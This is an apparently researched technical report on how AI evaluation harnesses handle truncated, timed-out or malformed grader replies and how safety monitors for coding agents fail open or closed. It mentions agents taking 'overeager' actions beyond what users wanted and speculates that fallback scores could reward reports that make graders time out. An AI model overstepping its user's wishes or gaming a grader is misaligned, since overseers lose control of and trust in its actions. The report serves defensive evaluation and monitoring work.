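Graders that don't reason can also run out of tokens if their limit is very low. In *Inside the Unfair Judge*, Xu, Li and colleagues (2026) told seven graders to reply with a single whole number from 1 to 10 and allowed them 16 tokens. Some graders wrote other text first and reached the limit before giving the number. Other replies failed in other ways, such as by giving a verbal grade ("Score: high"), a range ("7–8") or a number outside the scale. Xu and colleagues excluded all these replies from their analysis.

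The first two result columns below come from the paper. The third is their product, the share of all replies that the limit cut off before the score. This share should not exceed the share of replies that reached the limit, which is in the last column.

| Grader | No usable score | Of these, cut before the score | Implied share of all replies | Reported share that reached the limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
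| Llama-3.1-8B | 2.6% | 31% | 0.81% | 0.8% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 2.1% | 40% | 0.84% | 0.6% |
| Qwen3-14B | 1.8% | 47% | 0.85% | 0.4% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 1.6% | 34% | 0.54% | 0.5% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 1.4% | 32% | 0.45% | 0.3% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 1.1% | 18% | 0.20% | 0.2% |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.9% | 11% | 0.10% | 0.1% |

For Qwen3-14B, the implied share is twice the reported one, and the two shares don't match for Gemma-3-12B or Llama-3.3-70B either, so the breakdown is only a rough guide. By either figure, fewer than 1% of each grader's replies were cut off.

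### What to do with unfinished reasoning

A harness that detects a truncated reply can record the item as having no verdict. This keeps the failure visible but lowers coverage, and the reply must still be paid for. At an illustrative $10 per million output tokens, a reply of 32,768 tokens costs 33 cents. The harness could also rerun the item with a higher limit, but this costs more and makes the run harder to compare with one that allowed a single attempt.

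Another option is to force an answer. The harness can send the prompt and the partial trace back to the same model and ask for an immediate answer, or it can give the partial trace to a second model, which then decides.

Wang, Xue and colleagues (2026), in *Truncated Reasoning Under a Budget*, compared forced answers with second readers. Seven reasoning models answered multiple-choice questions from five benchmarks in science, medicine and other subjects, so the experiment bears on grading only by analogy. Wang and colleagues saved the traces of 15,377 runs and then cut them at fixed lengths. A run that had finished before the cut kept its own answer.

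Two models served as second readers. Jev, from TypeSafe AI, picks one option from a fixed list without writing any text. GPT-6 Luna, a general OpenAI model, was tested both through a similar option-picking interface and in the ordinary way. The readers received the question, the options and roughly the last 1,000 tokens of reasoning before the cut. The table shows average accuracy, using Luna's results from the option-picking interface. The full runs scored 76.9%.

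| Reasoning tokens allowed | Forced answer | Luna reads the trace | Jev reads the trace |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 53.4% | 54.2% | 68.0% |
| 500 | 65.5% | 67.2% | 73.9% |
| 1,500 | 71.7% | 72.9% | 75.8% |
| 4,000 | 75.0% | 74.7% | 76.5% |
| 16,000 | 76.8% | 76.5% | 77.0% |

At 1,500 tokens, Jev beat forced answers by 4.1 points overall and by 8.6 points on questions where the model was cut off before giving its own answer. The overall difference was statistically significant in 17 of the 35 combinations of model and benchmark, and forced answers were not significantly better in any. Using Jev cost an estimated 34.5% as much as a full run, compared with 38.3% for forced answers, because Jev is cheap and reads only the end of the trace.

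These results don't show that a second reader generally beats a forced answer. Luna gained only about one point at 1,500 tokens and fell slightly behind forced answers from 4,000 tokens on. Jev's lead was largest with no trace at all, so much of it probably comes from how well Jev answers these questions by itself. The shorter excerpt doesn't explain the lead, because when Wang and colleagues gave both methods the same last 1,000 tokens of the cut traces, Jev still answered 65.0% of the questions correctly, compared with 57.0% for forced answering.

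How the answer is forced also matters. Wang and colleagues could use a stricter protocol for requesting the answer with five of the seven models, and Jev's overall lead among those five was only 2.9 points. Part of the 4.1 points may therefore reflect a poor way of asking, although the two models without the strict protocol may also differ in other ways.

Unfinished reasoning can also mislead a reader. After reading the first tenth of each trace, Jev corrected its original answer on 6.2% of the questions but abandoned a right answer on 3.7%. By the end of the traces, it had corrected 14.4% and abandoned 5.2%. The effect of cutting also depended on the subject. With reasoning cut at 1,500 tokens, Jev scored 6.3 points lower than the full runs on GPQA-Diamond, a set of very hard science questions, but one point higher on a difficult medical benchmark.

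A second reader that receives the rubric and the answer along with the partial trace could grade the item by itself. The recorded verdict might then depend little on the original grader, which is a problem if the test is supposed to use one grader throughout. A reader that receives only the trace has nothing else to rely on. Many graders go through an answer from start to finish, so a trace that stops halfway may cover only the steps that were right. No study here tested either arrangement with a grader's reasoning.

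### How a parser can invent a verdict

All of these options require the harness to detect the cut. If it doesn't, and the parser receives the reasoning as well as the answer, the parser may extract a verdict that the grader never gave. This can happen if a local model returns everything as one text, or if the harness reads the reasoning field because the answer field is empty, but not if the provider hides the reasoning.

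The six-level parser used by Laddha and colleagues shows how. The following trace is a constructed example and does not come from any study. The reference answer is loan B, the response under examination recommends loan A, and the grader reaches its limit after these words:

> The reference names loan B. The response finds the correct interest for loan A but then treats loan B's monthly rate as a yearly rate, so

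The parser tries each level in turn and stops at the first match.

| Level | What the parser looks for | Result on this trace |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | a verdict in a formatted box | no match |
| 2 | a verdict in bold type | no match |
| 3 | a labelled verdict, such as "verdict: …" or "the answer is …" | no match |
| 4 | a reply or first line that starts with "correct" or "incorrect" | no match |
| 5 | a concluding sentence, such as "the solution is …" or "therefore, …" | no match |
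| 6 | the last "correct" or "incorrect" anywhere in the text | "correct", from "the correct interest" |

The harness records Correct, although the grader had just found the mistake that makes the response wrong. If the grader had written "uses an incorrect rate for loan B", the parser would have returned Incorrect. That label would be right only by chance, because in both cases the parser matches a stray word before the grader has reached a conclusion.

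Laddha and colleagues rate the sixth level as low in confidence, but a truncated trace can also match the first level, which has the highest rating. When a level has several matches, the parser takes the last one, on the assumption that a model's final statement is its verdict. Suppose the grader starts by restating its instructions, including both permitted boxes, CORRECT and then INCORRECT. If it reaches the limit before adding its own box, the parser returns Incorrect at the first level.

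A high share of readable verdicts therefore doesn't prove that a grader finished its replies. It is safer to check whether a reply was cut off before parsing it, give the parser only the final answer and not the reasoning, and return Undefined unless that answer has the required format. The score parser in *Inside the Unfair Judge* is closer to this design, because it rejects a reply that contains several numbers if none is marked as the score. Strict parsing lowers coverage, because it also rejects some complete replies that a human would understand.

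Parsers can also reverse a verdict that the grader did give. Aamir and Bin Adil (2026), in *No Usable Linear "Capitulation Direction" in Two Small LLMs*, asked small models trivia questions, challenged their answers and used Claude Haiku 4.5 to grade the replies. In a pilot, the harness recorded 190 verdicts of CORRECT, 10 of RETRACTED and none of INCORRECT. These counts implied that a 1.5-billion-parameter model had initially answered every trivia question correctly, but Aamir and Bin Adil had read transcripts with plainly wrong answers.

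The error occurred because the parser first checked whether the grader's reply contained "CORRECT", which is also part of "INCORRECT", so it recorded every INCORRECT as CORRECT. Aamir and Bin Adil changed the parser to match whole words and to look for INCORRECT first. They had stored the transcripts separately from the grades, so they could fix such errors by regrading in minutes, without repeating the hours of transcript generation.

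The output limit did not contribute to that bug, and the impossible count revealed it. Verdicts invented from truncated reasoning would be harder to spot. Such reasoning may contain both "correct" and "incorrect", so the invented verdicts would probably be a plausible mixture of the two.

### Reserving tokens for the answer

The direct remedy is to keep part of the output limit for the answer:

reasoning limit = output limit − tokens reserved for the answer

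If the output limit is 2,000 tokens and 200 are reserved for the verdict, the harness ends the reasoning at 1,800 tokens and the grader writes its verdict in the remaining 200. The Qwen models in the legal study had no such reserve. OpenAI advises leaving 25,000 tokens free for the reasoning and answer together, so a long reasoning trace can still use all of them and leave none for the answer.

Reserving tokens for the verdict leaves fewer for reasoning. A grader that needs 1,900 tokens of reasoning and 50 for its verdict would finish within an undivided limit of 2,000, but if 200 of those tokens are reserved, it has to stop reasoning 100 tokens early. A developer can avoid this by raising the output limit by the size of the reserve, which costs more only on items that use the extra tokens.

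If the service has no separate limit for reasoning, the harness can get the same effect with a second call that forces an answer. That call has to send the prompt again, along with the partial trace. At illustrative prices of $2 per million input tokens and $10 per million output tokens, the costs for one item cut off during reasoning are as follows.

| Length of prompt | First call (1,800 tokens of reasoning) | Second call (up to 200 tokens of answer) | Increase |
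|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 tokens | 2.0 cents | 0.8 cents | 38% |
| 20,000 tokens | 5.8 cents | 4.6 cents | 79% |

Only items whose reasoning was cut off need the second call. If the limit cuts off 1% of items, as in the legal study, the run costs less than 1% more. Cached input may make the second call even cheaper.

The larger problem is that forced verdicts are less accurate. On the questions that Wang and colleagues cut at 1,500 tokens, forced answers were right only 56% of the time. With a limit of 16,000 tokens, forced answering scored 76.8% over all questions, almost the same as the full runs, mainly because most runs finished before the limit. A reserve is therefore a good safeguard for the few items that overrun a generous limit, but a poor way to save money by setting a tight limit, because many verdicts would then come from unfinished reasoning and be indistinguishable from the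 rest.

Lowering the effort setting may be a better way to save money than cutting reasoning off. In a separate comparison, Wang and colleagues had Luna answer alone at low effort. This cost less than stopping any of the seven reasoning models at 1,500 tokens and passing the trace to Jev, and it was at least as accurate in 18 of 28 comparisons.

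## Timeouts and failed calls: what is recorded and how it shifts the score

A grader that reaches its output limit usually still returns some text, but a call that times out, or that an overloaded service refuses, gives the harness nothing to parse. The harness can then retry the call, record a missing score, or fill in a value that no grader gave. This choice can determine which of two systems scores higher, even though developers may make it in one line of error-handling code.

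### What a retry can fix

Retries work well against faults that have nothing to do with the item, such as a dropped connection or a brief overload. If each call fails with probability f, independently of the others, then n calls all fail with probability fⁿ. At f = 3%, with up to three calls per item, every call fails for about three items in 100,000.

Other items fail every time. The prompt may be too long for the grader to finish before the timeout, or the grader may be unable to produce the required format. If d is the share of such items, then

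items without a verdict after n calls = d + (1 − d) × fⁿ

With d = 2% and f = 3%, a run of 10,000 items has about 494 gaps after one call per item, 209 after two and 200 after three. Those 200 would remain even after fifty calls. A developer who logs the count after each attempt can see when retrying no longer helps.

The length of the pause between retries matters too. In *Likert or Not*, Godfrey, Nie and colleagues (2025) had four language models score how relevant search results are to a query. Their harness retries a failed call up to three times, waiting 2 seconds before each retry. If the service refuses calls immediately, a ten-second outage is enough to use up all the retries.

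*ClawEnvKit* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) allows more time. The software generates test tasks for AI agents, runs the agents and grades them. When a call to the agent's model fails, it waits a random 2 to 4 seconds, multiplied by the attempt number, and retries up to five times, though another part of the paper gives the limit as three. Five waits total 30 to 60 seconds, and the randomness keeps parallel calls from all retrying at the same moment.

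An outer time limit can cut such a schedule short. Each of the agent's calls can run for up to 120 seconds, but the whole task is limited to 300. If every call times out, the agent gets two full attempts and about 50 seconds of a third, no matter how many retries are allowed.

Retrying can also change which verdict is recorded. As a hypothetical example, suppose that without a time limit a grader would reach "incorrect" on a hard item in 60% of runs and "correct" in the other 40%. The "incorrect" runs always involve long reasoning and half of them time out, while the "correct" runs are quick and always finish. Of the runs that finish, 40 in 70 (57%) end in "correct". A harness that retries until it gets a verdict will therefore usually record "correct", although the grader would usually reach "incorrect" if it had enough time. This effect arises whenever one verdict takes longer to reach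 than the other.

### Gaps that return on every run

DeShong, Kannan and colleagues (2026), in *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth*, give an unusually full account of missing scores. They tested five graders on an AI coach for dental hygiene students. Two small models, each trained on three different amounts of data, answered the same 200 scenarios, which gave 1,200 answers. Each grader was supposed to give 8,400 scores, rating every answer on seven qualities such as correctness and safety.

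| Grader | Missing scores (of 8,400) | Answers with a gap (of 1,200) | Where most gaps fell |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4-31B | 137 (1.6%) | 125 (10.4%) | correctness (57), completeness (50) |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 54 (0.6%) | 53 (4.4%) | instruction following (25) |
| Granite-4.2-30B | 7 (0.1%) | 7 (0.6%) | – |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 0 | 0 | – |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 0 | 0 | – |

The first three graders ran on local hardware at temperature 0. When DeShong and colleagues reran the missing items, the same scores were missing again. They conclude that the graders had trouble processing those answers and that the run had not skipped them. The two commercial graders had no missing scores, but they ran through a chat interface, so their results may not be comparable.

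Gemma's missing scores were more common with longer prompts. Of the 137, 107 were for correctness and completeness, which are also the only two qualities whose prompts include a reference answer. But length can't fully explain the missing scores for every grader. Qwen3.8 most often failed on instruction following, where the prompt has no reference answer. Of its 25 missing scores there, 19 were for answers from one student model, Qwen3-8B. This was 3.2% of Qwen3-8B's answers, compared with 1.0% for the other student. Thirty-five of Qwen3-8B's answers had reached their own output limit and ended in repetitive or unrelated text, but they don't explain Qwen3.8's missing scores, because it scored all 35 on every quality. Gemma gave no completeness score for 5 of them.

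The table also shows that small failure rates add up when an answer gets several scores. Gemma failed on 1.6% of scores, but 10.4% of answers lacked at least one. Independent failures at that rate would have affected 10.9%. With a rubric of 40 separately graded points, a failure rate of 1% per point would leave a third of answers missing at least one score.

If a score is still missing after every retry, the harness has to change the call to get one. It can raise the output limit, allow more time, shorten or split the prompt, or send the item to another grader. At temperature 0, changing a sampling setting may be enough. The developer should record which items needed a changed call.

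### Repairing a malformed reply

If the grader replies in the wrong form, the harness may still be able to recover the verdict, most simply by applying a fixed rule. DeShong and colleagues told their graders to choose among five levels from 0 to 1, but 8.0% of Qwen3.8's scores fell between two levels. They rounded these scores to the nearest level, which changed no grader's average on any quality by more than 0.015.

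Harder cases need a repair prompt, which sends the faulty reply back to a model and asks for the same verdict in the required format. The repair prompt should contain the reply but not the graded answer. Otherwise, the model may grade the answer again, and the harness will record the new verdict as if it were the original. Repair prompts can't be used after a timeout, because there is no reply to send back.

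Whether a repair can work depends on what the model wrote, as the failures in *MATHLIBPR* (Xie, Liu and Zhang, 2026) illustrate. The study asked language models to review proposed changes to Mathlib, a large library of computer-checked mathematics, and predict whether the maintainers had accepted each one. The models had to return their reviews in JSON, a structured text format with named fields. With the fullest version of the prompt, the share of valid reviews was as follows.

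| Reviewer | Valid reviews | Typical invalid review |
|---|---|---|
| Codex (GPT-5.4) | 99.9% | – |
| Claude Code (Claude Sonnet 4.6) | 56.2% | nearly complete JSON with errors |
| Goedel-Prover-V2 | 13.5% | an analysis in ordinary prose |
| Kimina-Prover | 11.3% | a block of code |

A program or a second model could probably complete much of Claude Code's broken JSON. Goedel's prose may contain a verdict that another model could extract, but Kimina's code probably doesn't. Kimina and Goedel both specialise in proving theorems, and Xie and colleagues suspect that this training conflicts with the review format. If so, repeating the same request would produce the same kinds of output.

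Structured output, in which the provider restricts the model's reply to a format the developer has specified, prevents many such failures but does not prevent timeouts. Godfrey and colleagues report that it reduced format errors to practically zero with the two models that supported it, GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro.

### What different harnesses record

The value recorded after retries and repairs fail varies widely. The last column of the table gives the meaning of that value when it comes from a working grader.

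| Harness and failure | Attempts before giving up | Recorded value | Ordinary meaning of the value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Godfrey and colleagues, one document per call | up to 3 retries | 0 | completely irrelevant |
| Godfrey and colleagues, list of documents | up to 3 retries | last place, 0 | least relevant in the list |
| Li and colleagues, grader exceeds 30 seconds | none listed | 0.5 | partial success |
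| Mittal and colleagues, malformed rubric score | up to 3 retries | neutral | both answers equally good |
| Inspect, reply without a grade | no retry | no score | – |

Only Inspect, UK AISI's framework, shows that a score is missing. The other four rows contain values that a working grader could also have given, so nobody can count the failures from the scores alone.

The effect of a zero score on a search ranking depends heavily on which document receives it. Godfrey and colleagues ranked 100 documents per query and mainly measured the quality of the top ten. A zero does no harm when the grader fails on an irrelevant document, which belongs near the bottom anyway, but a failure on the best document pushes it out of the top ten. The harness records the same zero for network errors, timeouts and badly formatted replies.

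The fallback could also have affected the study's main comparison, between scoring documents one at a time and ranking them in lists. Format errors were more common with lists, because the model has to return a whole ranking and sometimes leaves documents out. Fallback values would therefore mostly have made lists look worse. This probably doesn't explain the results, because GPT-4o and Gemini had almost no format errors, and the advantage of lists depended more on the set of documents than on the model.

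ClawEnvKit's 0.5 looks like a fair compromise, but it is also one of the six scores that its grader, Claude Haiku, may choose. The effect on the final score is limited, because most of it comes from automatic checks, such as whether the agent called the right function. If the agent breaks no safety rule, then

score = 0.8 × completion + 0.2 × robustness

Robustness is the share of simulated service errors from which the agent recovers. For most tasks, the language model's verdicts make up at most 55% of completion. On those tasks, a failed grading call can therefore move the score by at most 0.8 × 0.55 × 0.5 = 0.22, upwards for an agent that deserved a 0 and downwards for one that deserved a 1.

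One of the published tasks asks the agent for a status report on a team's work. Automatic checks make up 55% of the completion score and the grader's score makes up 45%. An agent that passes every automatic check but writes a poor analysis, which the grader would score at 0.3, should get 0.55 + 0.45 × 0.3 = 0.685. If the grading calls fail, the fallback score of 0.5 gives 0.775, and a fallback of zero would give 0.55. Leaving out the grader's part and rescaling the rest would give a perfect 1. Here 0.5 gives a result closer to the correct score than either alternative, because the automatic checks and the grader measure different things and one can't replace the other.

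Li and colleagues looked for grading errors in 52 runs where the agent had made at least ten calls but scored below 0.4. They found no valid solution with an unfairly low score. This check would not have exposed the 0.5 fallback, because an otherwise faultless run with failed grading calls still scores at least 0.78 on most tasks, and the fallback raises the score of a bad run.

They also offer the tasks for training agents, where the fallback could do more harm. If an agent's reports typically score below 0.5, a report that makes the grader time out scores higher than usual. Training might then favour such reports, for instance very long ones. This is speculation, but developers could rule out the effect by excluding failed gradings from training.

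Mittal and colleagues, whose truncated prompts came up earlier, use a model in another part of the study to score which of two pieces of code is better on points such as readability. They use these scores to explain why graders and developers disagree. A neutral score can mean that the two pieces are equally good, that the score is missing, or that the model's choice changed when the order was reversed. A second run agreed closely with the first, with a correlation of 0.91, but this does not rule out persistent failures, which would produce the same neutral score both times.

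### How missing verdicts move a score

The effect of any fallback follows from a short calculation. Let r be the coverage, p the pass rate among graded items and v the fallback value. The reported score is

reported score = r × p + (1 − r) × v

Now let q be the pass rate that the grader would have given the missing items if its calls had succeeded. The score without failures would have been r × p + (1 − r) × q, so the error is

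error = (1 − r) × (v − q)

A fallback value v gives the correct score only if it equals q, the rate at which the missing items would have passed. Dropping the missing items gives the same score as setting v to p, the pass rate of the graded items, so it is correct only if the missing items would have passed as often as the graded ones.

The value of q is unknown but lies between 0 and 1, so the score without failures must lie between r × p and r × p + (1 − r). The width of this range is 1 − r, the share of missing verdicts. Among the local graders in the dental study, that share was at most 1.6% overall, while in the Mathlib study it ranged from 0.1% to almost 89%. Testing more items does not narrow the range. With 10,000 items, the standard error of a pass rate is at most half a percentage point, but if a tenth of the verdicts are missing, the range is still ten percentage points wide.

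Suppose a developer compares two systems on 1,000 questions. System A writes short answers, and the grader returns a verdict on 99% of them. System B writes long answers, and the grader times out on 10% of them. Among the graded answers, 70% of A's and 75% of B's pass. Among the ungraded answers, 70% of A's and 65% of B's would have passed.

| What the harness does with missing verdicts | System A | System B | Leader |
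|---|---|---|---|
| Records 0 | 69.3% | 67.5% | A |
| Records 0.5 | 69.8% | 72.5% | B |
| Drops them | 70.0% | 75.0% | B |
| Score if no call had failed | 70.0% | 74.0% | B |
| Lowest and highest possible score | 69.3–70.3% | 67.5–77.5% | unclear |

With a fallback of zero, the ranking is wrong because B, the better system by the grader's own standard, loses too many verdicts to keep its lead. At these pass rates, B falls behind when its coverage drops below 0.693 / 0.75 = 92.4%. If its coverage were above 0.703 / 0.75 = 93.7%, B would lead regardless of how the missing answers would have been graded.

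The lowest score assumes that every missing answer fails and the highest that every one passes, which is rarely plausible. If the developer assumes that the missing answers' pass rate is within 20 points of the others', B's range shrinks to 73–77% and B stays ahead. A better option is to grade some of the missing answers by hand or with a much longer timeout. Grading a random sample of 30 of B's 100 missing answers estimates their pass rate, q, to within about 17 points. Since only a tenth of the verdicts are missing, B's overall score is then known to within about 1.7 points.

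The same reasoning applies to average scores. In the dental study, Gemma gave the two fully trained student models average correctness scores of 0.927 (Granite) and 0.942 (Qwen). Of these models' 400 answers, 22 lacked a correctness score from at least one grader, mainly Gemma. If Gemma failed on 11 answers from each student, the average over all answers could be anywhere from 0.876 to 0.931 for Granite and from 0.890 to 0.945 for Qwen, so the missing scores could easily reverse the difference. DeShong and colleagues found no reliable difference between the two students in any case.

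### When dropping missing verdicts is harmless

Dropping missing grades does not skew the score if the failures are unrelated to whether the answers would pass, as when an outage interrupts a run at random. Timeouts can skew it because they tend to hit long answers, which may be better or worse than short ones.

Suppose a system gives 800 short answers, of which 80% pass, and 200 long ones, of which 50% pass. Its overall pass rate is 74%. The table shows what happens when 100 verdicts go missing for different reasons.

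| Cause of the 100 gaps | Gaps dropped | Gaps recorded as 0 | Gaps recorded as 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| An outage that affects a tenth of short and of long answers | 74.0% | 66.6% | 71.6% |
| Timeouts on half of the long answers | 76.7% | 69.0% | 74.0% |

Dropping the failed calls is the only method that gives the right score after the outage, but after the timeouts it inflates the system's score because the remaining answers include too few long ones. Scoring the timed-out calls as 0.5 is exactly right in this case, but only because the long answers happen to pass half the time.

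A developer who has recorded the length of each answer can correct for the timeouts. Suppose 80% of the original answers were short and 20% were long, and that the graded short answers pass 80% of the time and the graded long ones 50%. Weighting these pass rates by the original shares gives 0.8 × 80% + 0.2 × 50% = 74%. The correction works if the long answers that timed out are no different from the long ones that were graded, but not if the grader timed out on the most confused ones.

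One way to compare systems that answer the same questions is to keep only the questions on which all of them have a verdict. DeShong and colleagues do something similar with graders, comparing them only on answers that all five scored. Every grader is then compared on the same material, but, as they acknowledge, the results apply only to answers that are easy enough to grade. Comparing systems this way has the further drawback that a grader's failure on one system's long answer removes the question from every system's score.

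### When the tested system fails instead of its grader

The record should have separate entries for a system's failure to answer in time and a failed grading call, because only the first is evidence about the system. How to treat the system's failure depends on the purpose of the test.

*QuickScope* (Lundy, Raman and Leyton-Brown, 2026) counts a reply as correct if it takes more than 120 seconds, breaks off with an error or has no readable answer. QuickScope searches thousands of question templates for those that a model reliably gets wrong, and it uses most of its calls on templates that look hard. If these replies counted as wrong, the search could settle on templates that merely cause timeouts or formatting trouble.

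Timeouts hardly mattered in the tests, with a rate of at most 0.35%. Unreadable answers were far more common, and their rate depended on both the model and the task. On a set of grid puzzles, the rate was 5.2% for GPT-5.4 nano and 9.3% for GPT-5 mini. On arithmetic and logic problems, it was below 0.01% for GPT-5.4 nano and 4.6% for GPT-5 mini.

Lundy and colleagues correctly note that this rule can't inflate the measured error rates, but it can hide hard questions. For two of the three question sets, their fixed criterion confirms a template as hard only once they are confident that its error rate is at least 90%. A template with more than 10% unreadable replies can't meet that criterion, even if every readable answer is wrong. Counting unreadable replies as correct would also be a poor way to report a model's accuracy, since it would add 9.3 points to GPT-5 mini's score on the grid puzzles.

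Xie and colleagues instead count every invalid review as an error, including those that exceed the time limit. This makes sense for testing whether maintainers could rely on the reviewer, but it can mislead as a measure of judgment, as the comparison of the two coding agents shows. Both agents reviewed 500 changes that were ready to merge and 500 that were not. The last three rows are calculated from the published percentages.

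| | Codex | Claude Code |
|---|---|---|
| Invalid reviews | 0.1% | 43.8% |
| "Uncertain" | 4.1% | 17.3% |
| Right verdicts, share of all items | 52.0% | 25.0% |
| Right verdicts, share of definite verdicts | 54% | 64% |
| Right verdicts if every invalid review had been right | 52.1% | 68.8% |

Codex scores twice as high as Claude Code on the official measure, but Claude Code was right more often on the items it decided (64%, against 54% for Codex). Always answering "ready" would have been right on 55% of the items Claude Code decided and 50% of those Codex decided, so Claude Code's 64% reflects some real discrimination. However, the two agents did not decide the same items, and Claude Code may have finished mainly the easier ones. Running out of time was a large part of Claude Code's problem, since 35.8% of its most recent attempts exceeded the limit.

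A third option is to grade whatever the system has finished when its time runs out. ClawEnvKit does this in one of its two set-ups, where the agent runs in a simple loop with a 300-second limit. In the other, the agent runs inside a container with its own software, and it scores zero if it times out. This difference favours the simple loop, so it can't explain why the loop scored among the lowest in the comparison.

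Terminal-Bench is the clearest example of how much time limits can matter. It has 89 tasks that agents carry out on the command line, and test programs, not language models, grade the results. Buchanan, Zhou and colleagues (2026) found in *Benchmarks as Software* that more than half of all failed attempts in version 2.1 ended in a timeout. The share ranged from 18% for agents using Google's Gemini CLI to 68% for those using Claude Code, although the two programs ran different models.

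At the standard time limit, GPT-5.4 scored about 20 points higher with OpenAI's Codex software than with a simpler program called Terminus-2. When Buchanan and colleagues allowed up to 32 times as long, that gap closed, and the gap for GPT-5.4 mini shrank from 30 points to 5. Most of the apparent difference in ability was due to speed. Other failures remained however much time the agents had, so a timeout doesn't prove that an agent would have succeeded with more time.

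In the earlier version, 2.0, some tasks had limits so tight that the reference solution or the test program could run out of time, memory or disk space. A correct solution could then fail because of its grader. Buchanan and colleagues raised these limits to at least 1.5 times what the reference solution and the test program needed. Developers could set the timeout for a model-based grader in a similar way, by timing the grader on the longest answers they expect and adding a margin.

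## Safety monitors whose check does not finish

When a safety monitor has to approve an agent's action and its check doesn't finish, the harness must still either run the action or refuse it. It can't leave the verdict blank, as it could when grading a finished test. Suppose an agent proposes to delete a folder on a company server and the call to the monitor times out. The harness can run the command, block it, ask a person or send the request to another model. The last two options only postpone the choice, since the person may be asleep and the second model may be unreachable too.

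### Availability against safety

The argument for failing open is that it keeps the system available. Algolia, a search company that also offers software for building AI agents, lets messages through when its guardrail (a model that filters them) is unavailable, so that a guardrail outage doesn't disrupt the agent.

The argument for failing closed is that people who switch on a safety check expect it to run. Penserai's *LLM Guardrails*, the documentation for the Acteon gateway, which checks actions before passing them on, gives this reason for blocking by default. It recommends failing open only if wrongly blocking an action would be worse than missing a violation, for example when the check is advisory and the process behind it must not stall.

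A rough cost comparison shows when each choice makes sense. Let d be the share of unchecked actions that are harmful. Failing closed is cheaper if

d × cost of a harmful action > (1 − d) × cost of a needless block

If one unchecked action in 1,000 is harmful, blocking them all is worthwhile only if a harmful action does more than 999 times as much harm as a needless block. Deleting a production database easily meets that threshold when a block causes a few seconds' delay. An off-topic answer from a shop's chatbot probably doesn't, because blocking unchecked answers leaves the customer with no answer. Blocking also does more harm the longer an outage lasts, since a single blocked action can soon be retried, but an hour without a monitor stops all work that needs one.

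### Fail-safe behaviour and fault tolerance

Engineers who build protection systems for dangerous machines distinguish two ways to handle a fault in the protection itself. Sakharov (2026), in *Physics in Safety and Safety in Physics*, explains them using the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator. A fault-tolerant system keeps protecting despite the fault, while a fail-safe system withdraws permission for the operation that needs the protection. The collider's beam may circulate only while the required permit signals arrive, so a broken signal path removes the permit just as a detected hazard would.

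A monitor can use both strategies, with retries and a backup model for fault tolerance and blocking as the fail-safe once those are exhausted. The backup model needs its own validation, because a severity threshold chosen for one model may not suit another. In Apollo Research's comparison, different monitors gave the same session very different severity scores.

The case that Sakharov warns against is a latent loss of protection, in which the protection has failed but the permission remains. The usual measure of how well a system avoids it is

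diagnostic coverage = probability of detecting a fault before the next time the protection is needed

An agent may need its monitor again within seconds, so checking the error log weekly would catch almost none of a fail-open monitor's failures in time. A fail-closed setup catches more of them automatically because the harness runs nothing without a positive verdict.

Sakharov notes that a fault needs to remove permission only for the operation that depends on the failed protection. For example, an agent that can't get approval for a shell command can still read files.

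### Claude Code's auto mode

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, has an auto mode in which a separate model called the classifier approves or blocks actions in place of the user. According to Anthropic's documentation from late November 2026, interactive terminal sessions start in auto mode by default from version 2.1.283. Unattended runs use auto mode only if the user selects it. File reads and most edits in the project folder skip the classifier, so it mostly checks shell commands and network access.

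Anthropic's error documentation, also from late November and covering versions up to 2.1.328, distinguishes several ways in which a check can fail.

| What goes wrong | Interactive session | Unattended session |
|---|---|---|
| The classifier model is unavailable, for example because of a timeout, an overload or a rate limit | The action does not run, and Claude usually retries | The same |
| Claude Code can't parse the classifier's reply | The action does not run, and a retry usually works | The same |
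| A separate safety filter refuses the classifier's request | The action does not run, and Claude turns to other tasks | The same, and the run continues |
| The conversation is too long for the classifier and Claude Code can't shorten it | The user gets a permission prompt | The action does not run, but the run continues |
| Anthropic's server runs the check and returns no verdict | The action does not run, and the turn ends after ten such responses in a row | The action does not run, and the run ends with an error after ten in a row |

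Anthropic gives no separate rule for unattended sessions in the first two cases. The last row applies to a newer setup in which the server checks actions as part of the agent's own model requests. If the server doesn't offer this review for a session, Claude Code sends its own classifier requests instead. A fallback classifier model also exists, but it seems to be meant for providers that don't offer the default model, not for short outages.

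Auto mode therefore fails closed, except in interactive sessions, where it prompts the user if the conversation is too long. According to the May 2026 version of Anthropic's *Error reference*, an unattended run aborted when the conversation outgrew the classifier's context window, because the transcript only grows and retrying can't succeed. By November, the run continued without the blocked action. This allows work that needs no check to continue, but whoever reads the result has to find out which steps are missing.

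One check does fail open. When a subagent (a second agent to which Claude has delegated part of a task) finishes, the classifier reviews its work. If the classifier is unavailable, the main agent still receives the subagent's report, with a note to verify the work before acting on it. In Sakharov's terms, this review is an alarm rather than an interlock, because it passes on information but blocks nothing. The subagent's individual actions have already gone through the usual checks, which reduces the risk.

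Shortening a long conversation can also cause a problem that produces no error. If a user writes "don't push", the classifier treats this as a reason to block a push, but it has to reread the message in the transcript at every check. Anthropic warns that automatic summarising can remove the message. The classifier then returns an ordinary verdict without the instruction that should have decided it. For a firm guarantee, Anthropic recommends a fixed rule, which doesn't depend on the transcript.

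The classifier's design suggests a further reason for failing closed. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes an earlier version with two stages. The first gave a one-token answer, and only the actions it flagged went to the second, which wrote out its reasoning. The first stage flagged 8.5% of ordinary actions and 93.4% of a small set of "overeager" ones, in which Claude had gone beyond what the user wanted. If second-stage calls failed at random, an overeager action would be about 11 times as likely as an ordinary one to end up without a verdict (0.934 / 0.085). Failing open would then let through actions that the first stage had already flagged.

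### What the agent and the user do next

An agent should respond differently to a missing verdict than to a denial. It makes sense to retry the same action after a timeout, but after a denial the agent should look for a safer way or ask. When a safety filter refuses the classifier's request, Claude Code tells Claude that the failure is not a judgment on the action. Before version 2.1.225, Claude received the same message as for an actual block, and these failures counted towards the limit on repeated blocks. OpenAI's *Auto-review* describes a similar distinction in the company's coding agent, Codex, which reports timeouts separately from denials and tells the agent that a timeout alone doesn't prove the action unsafe.

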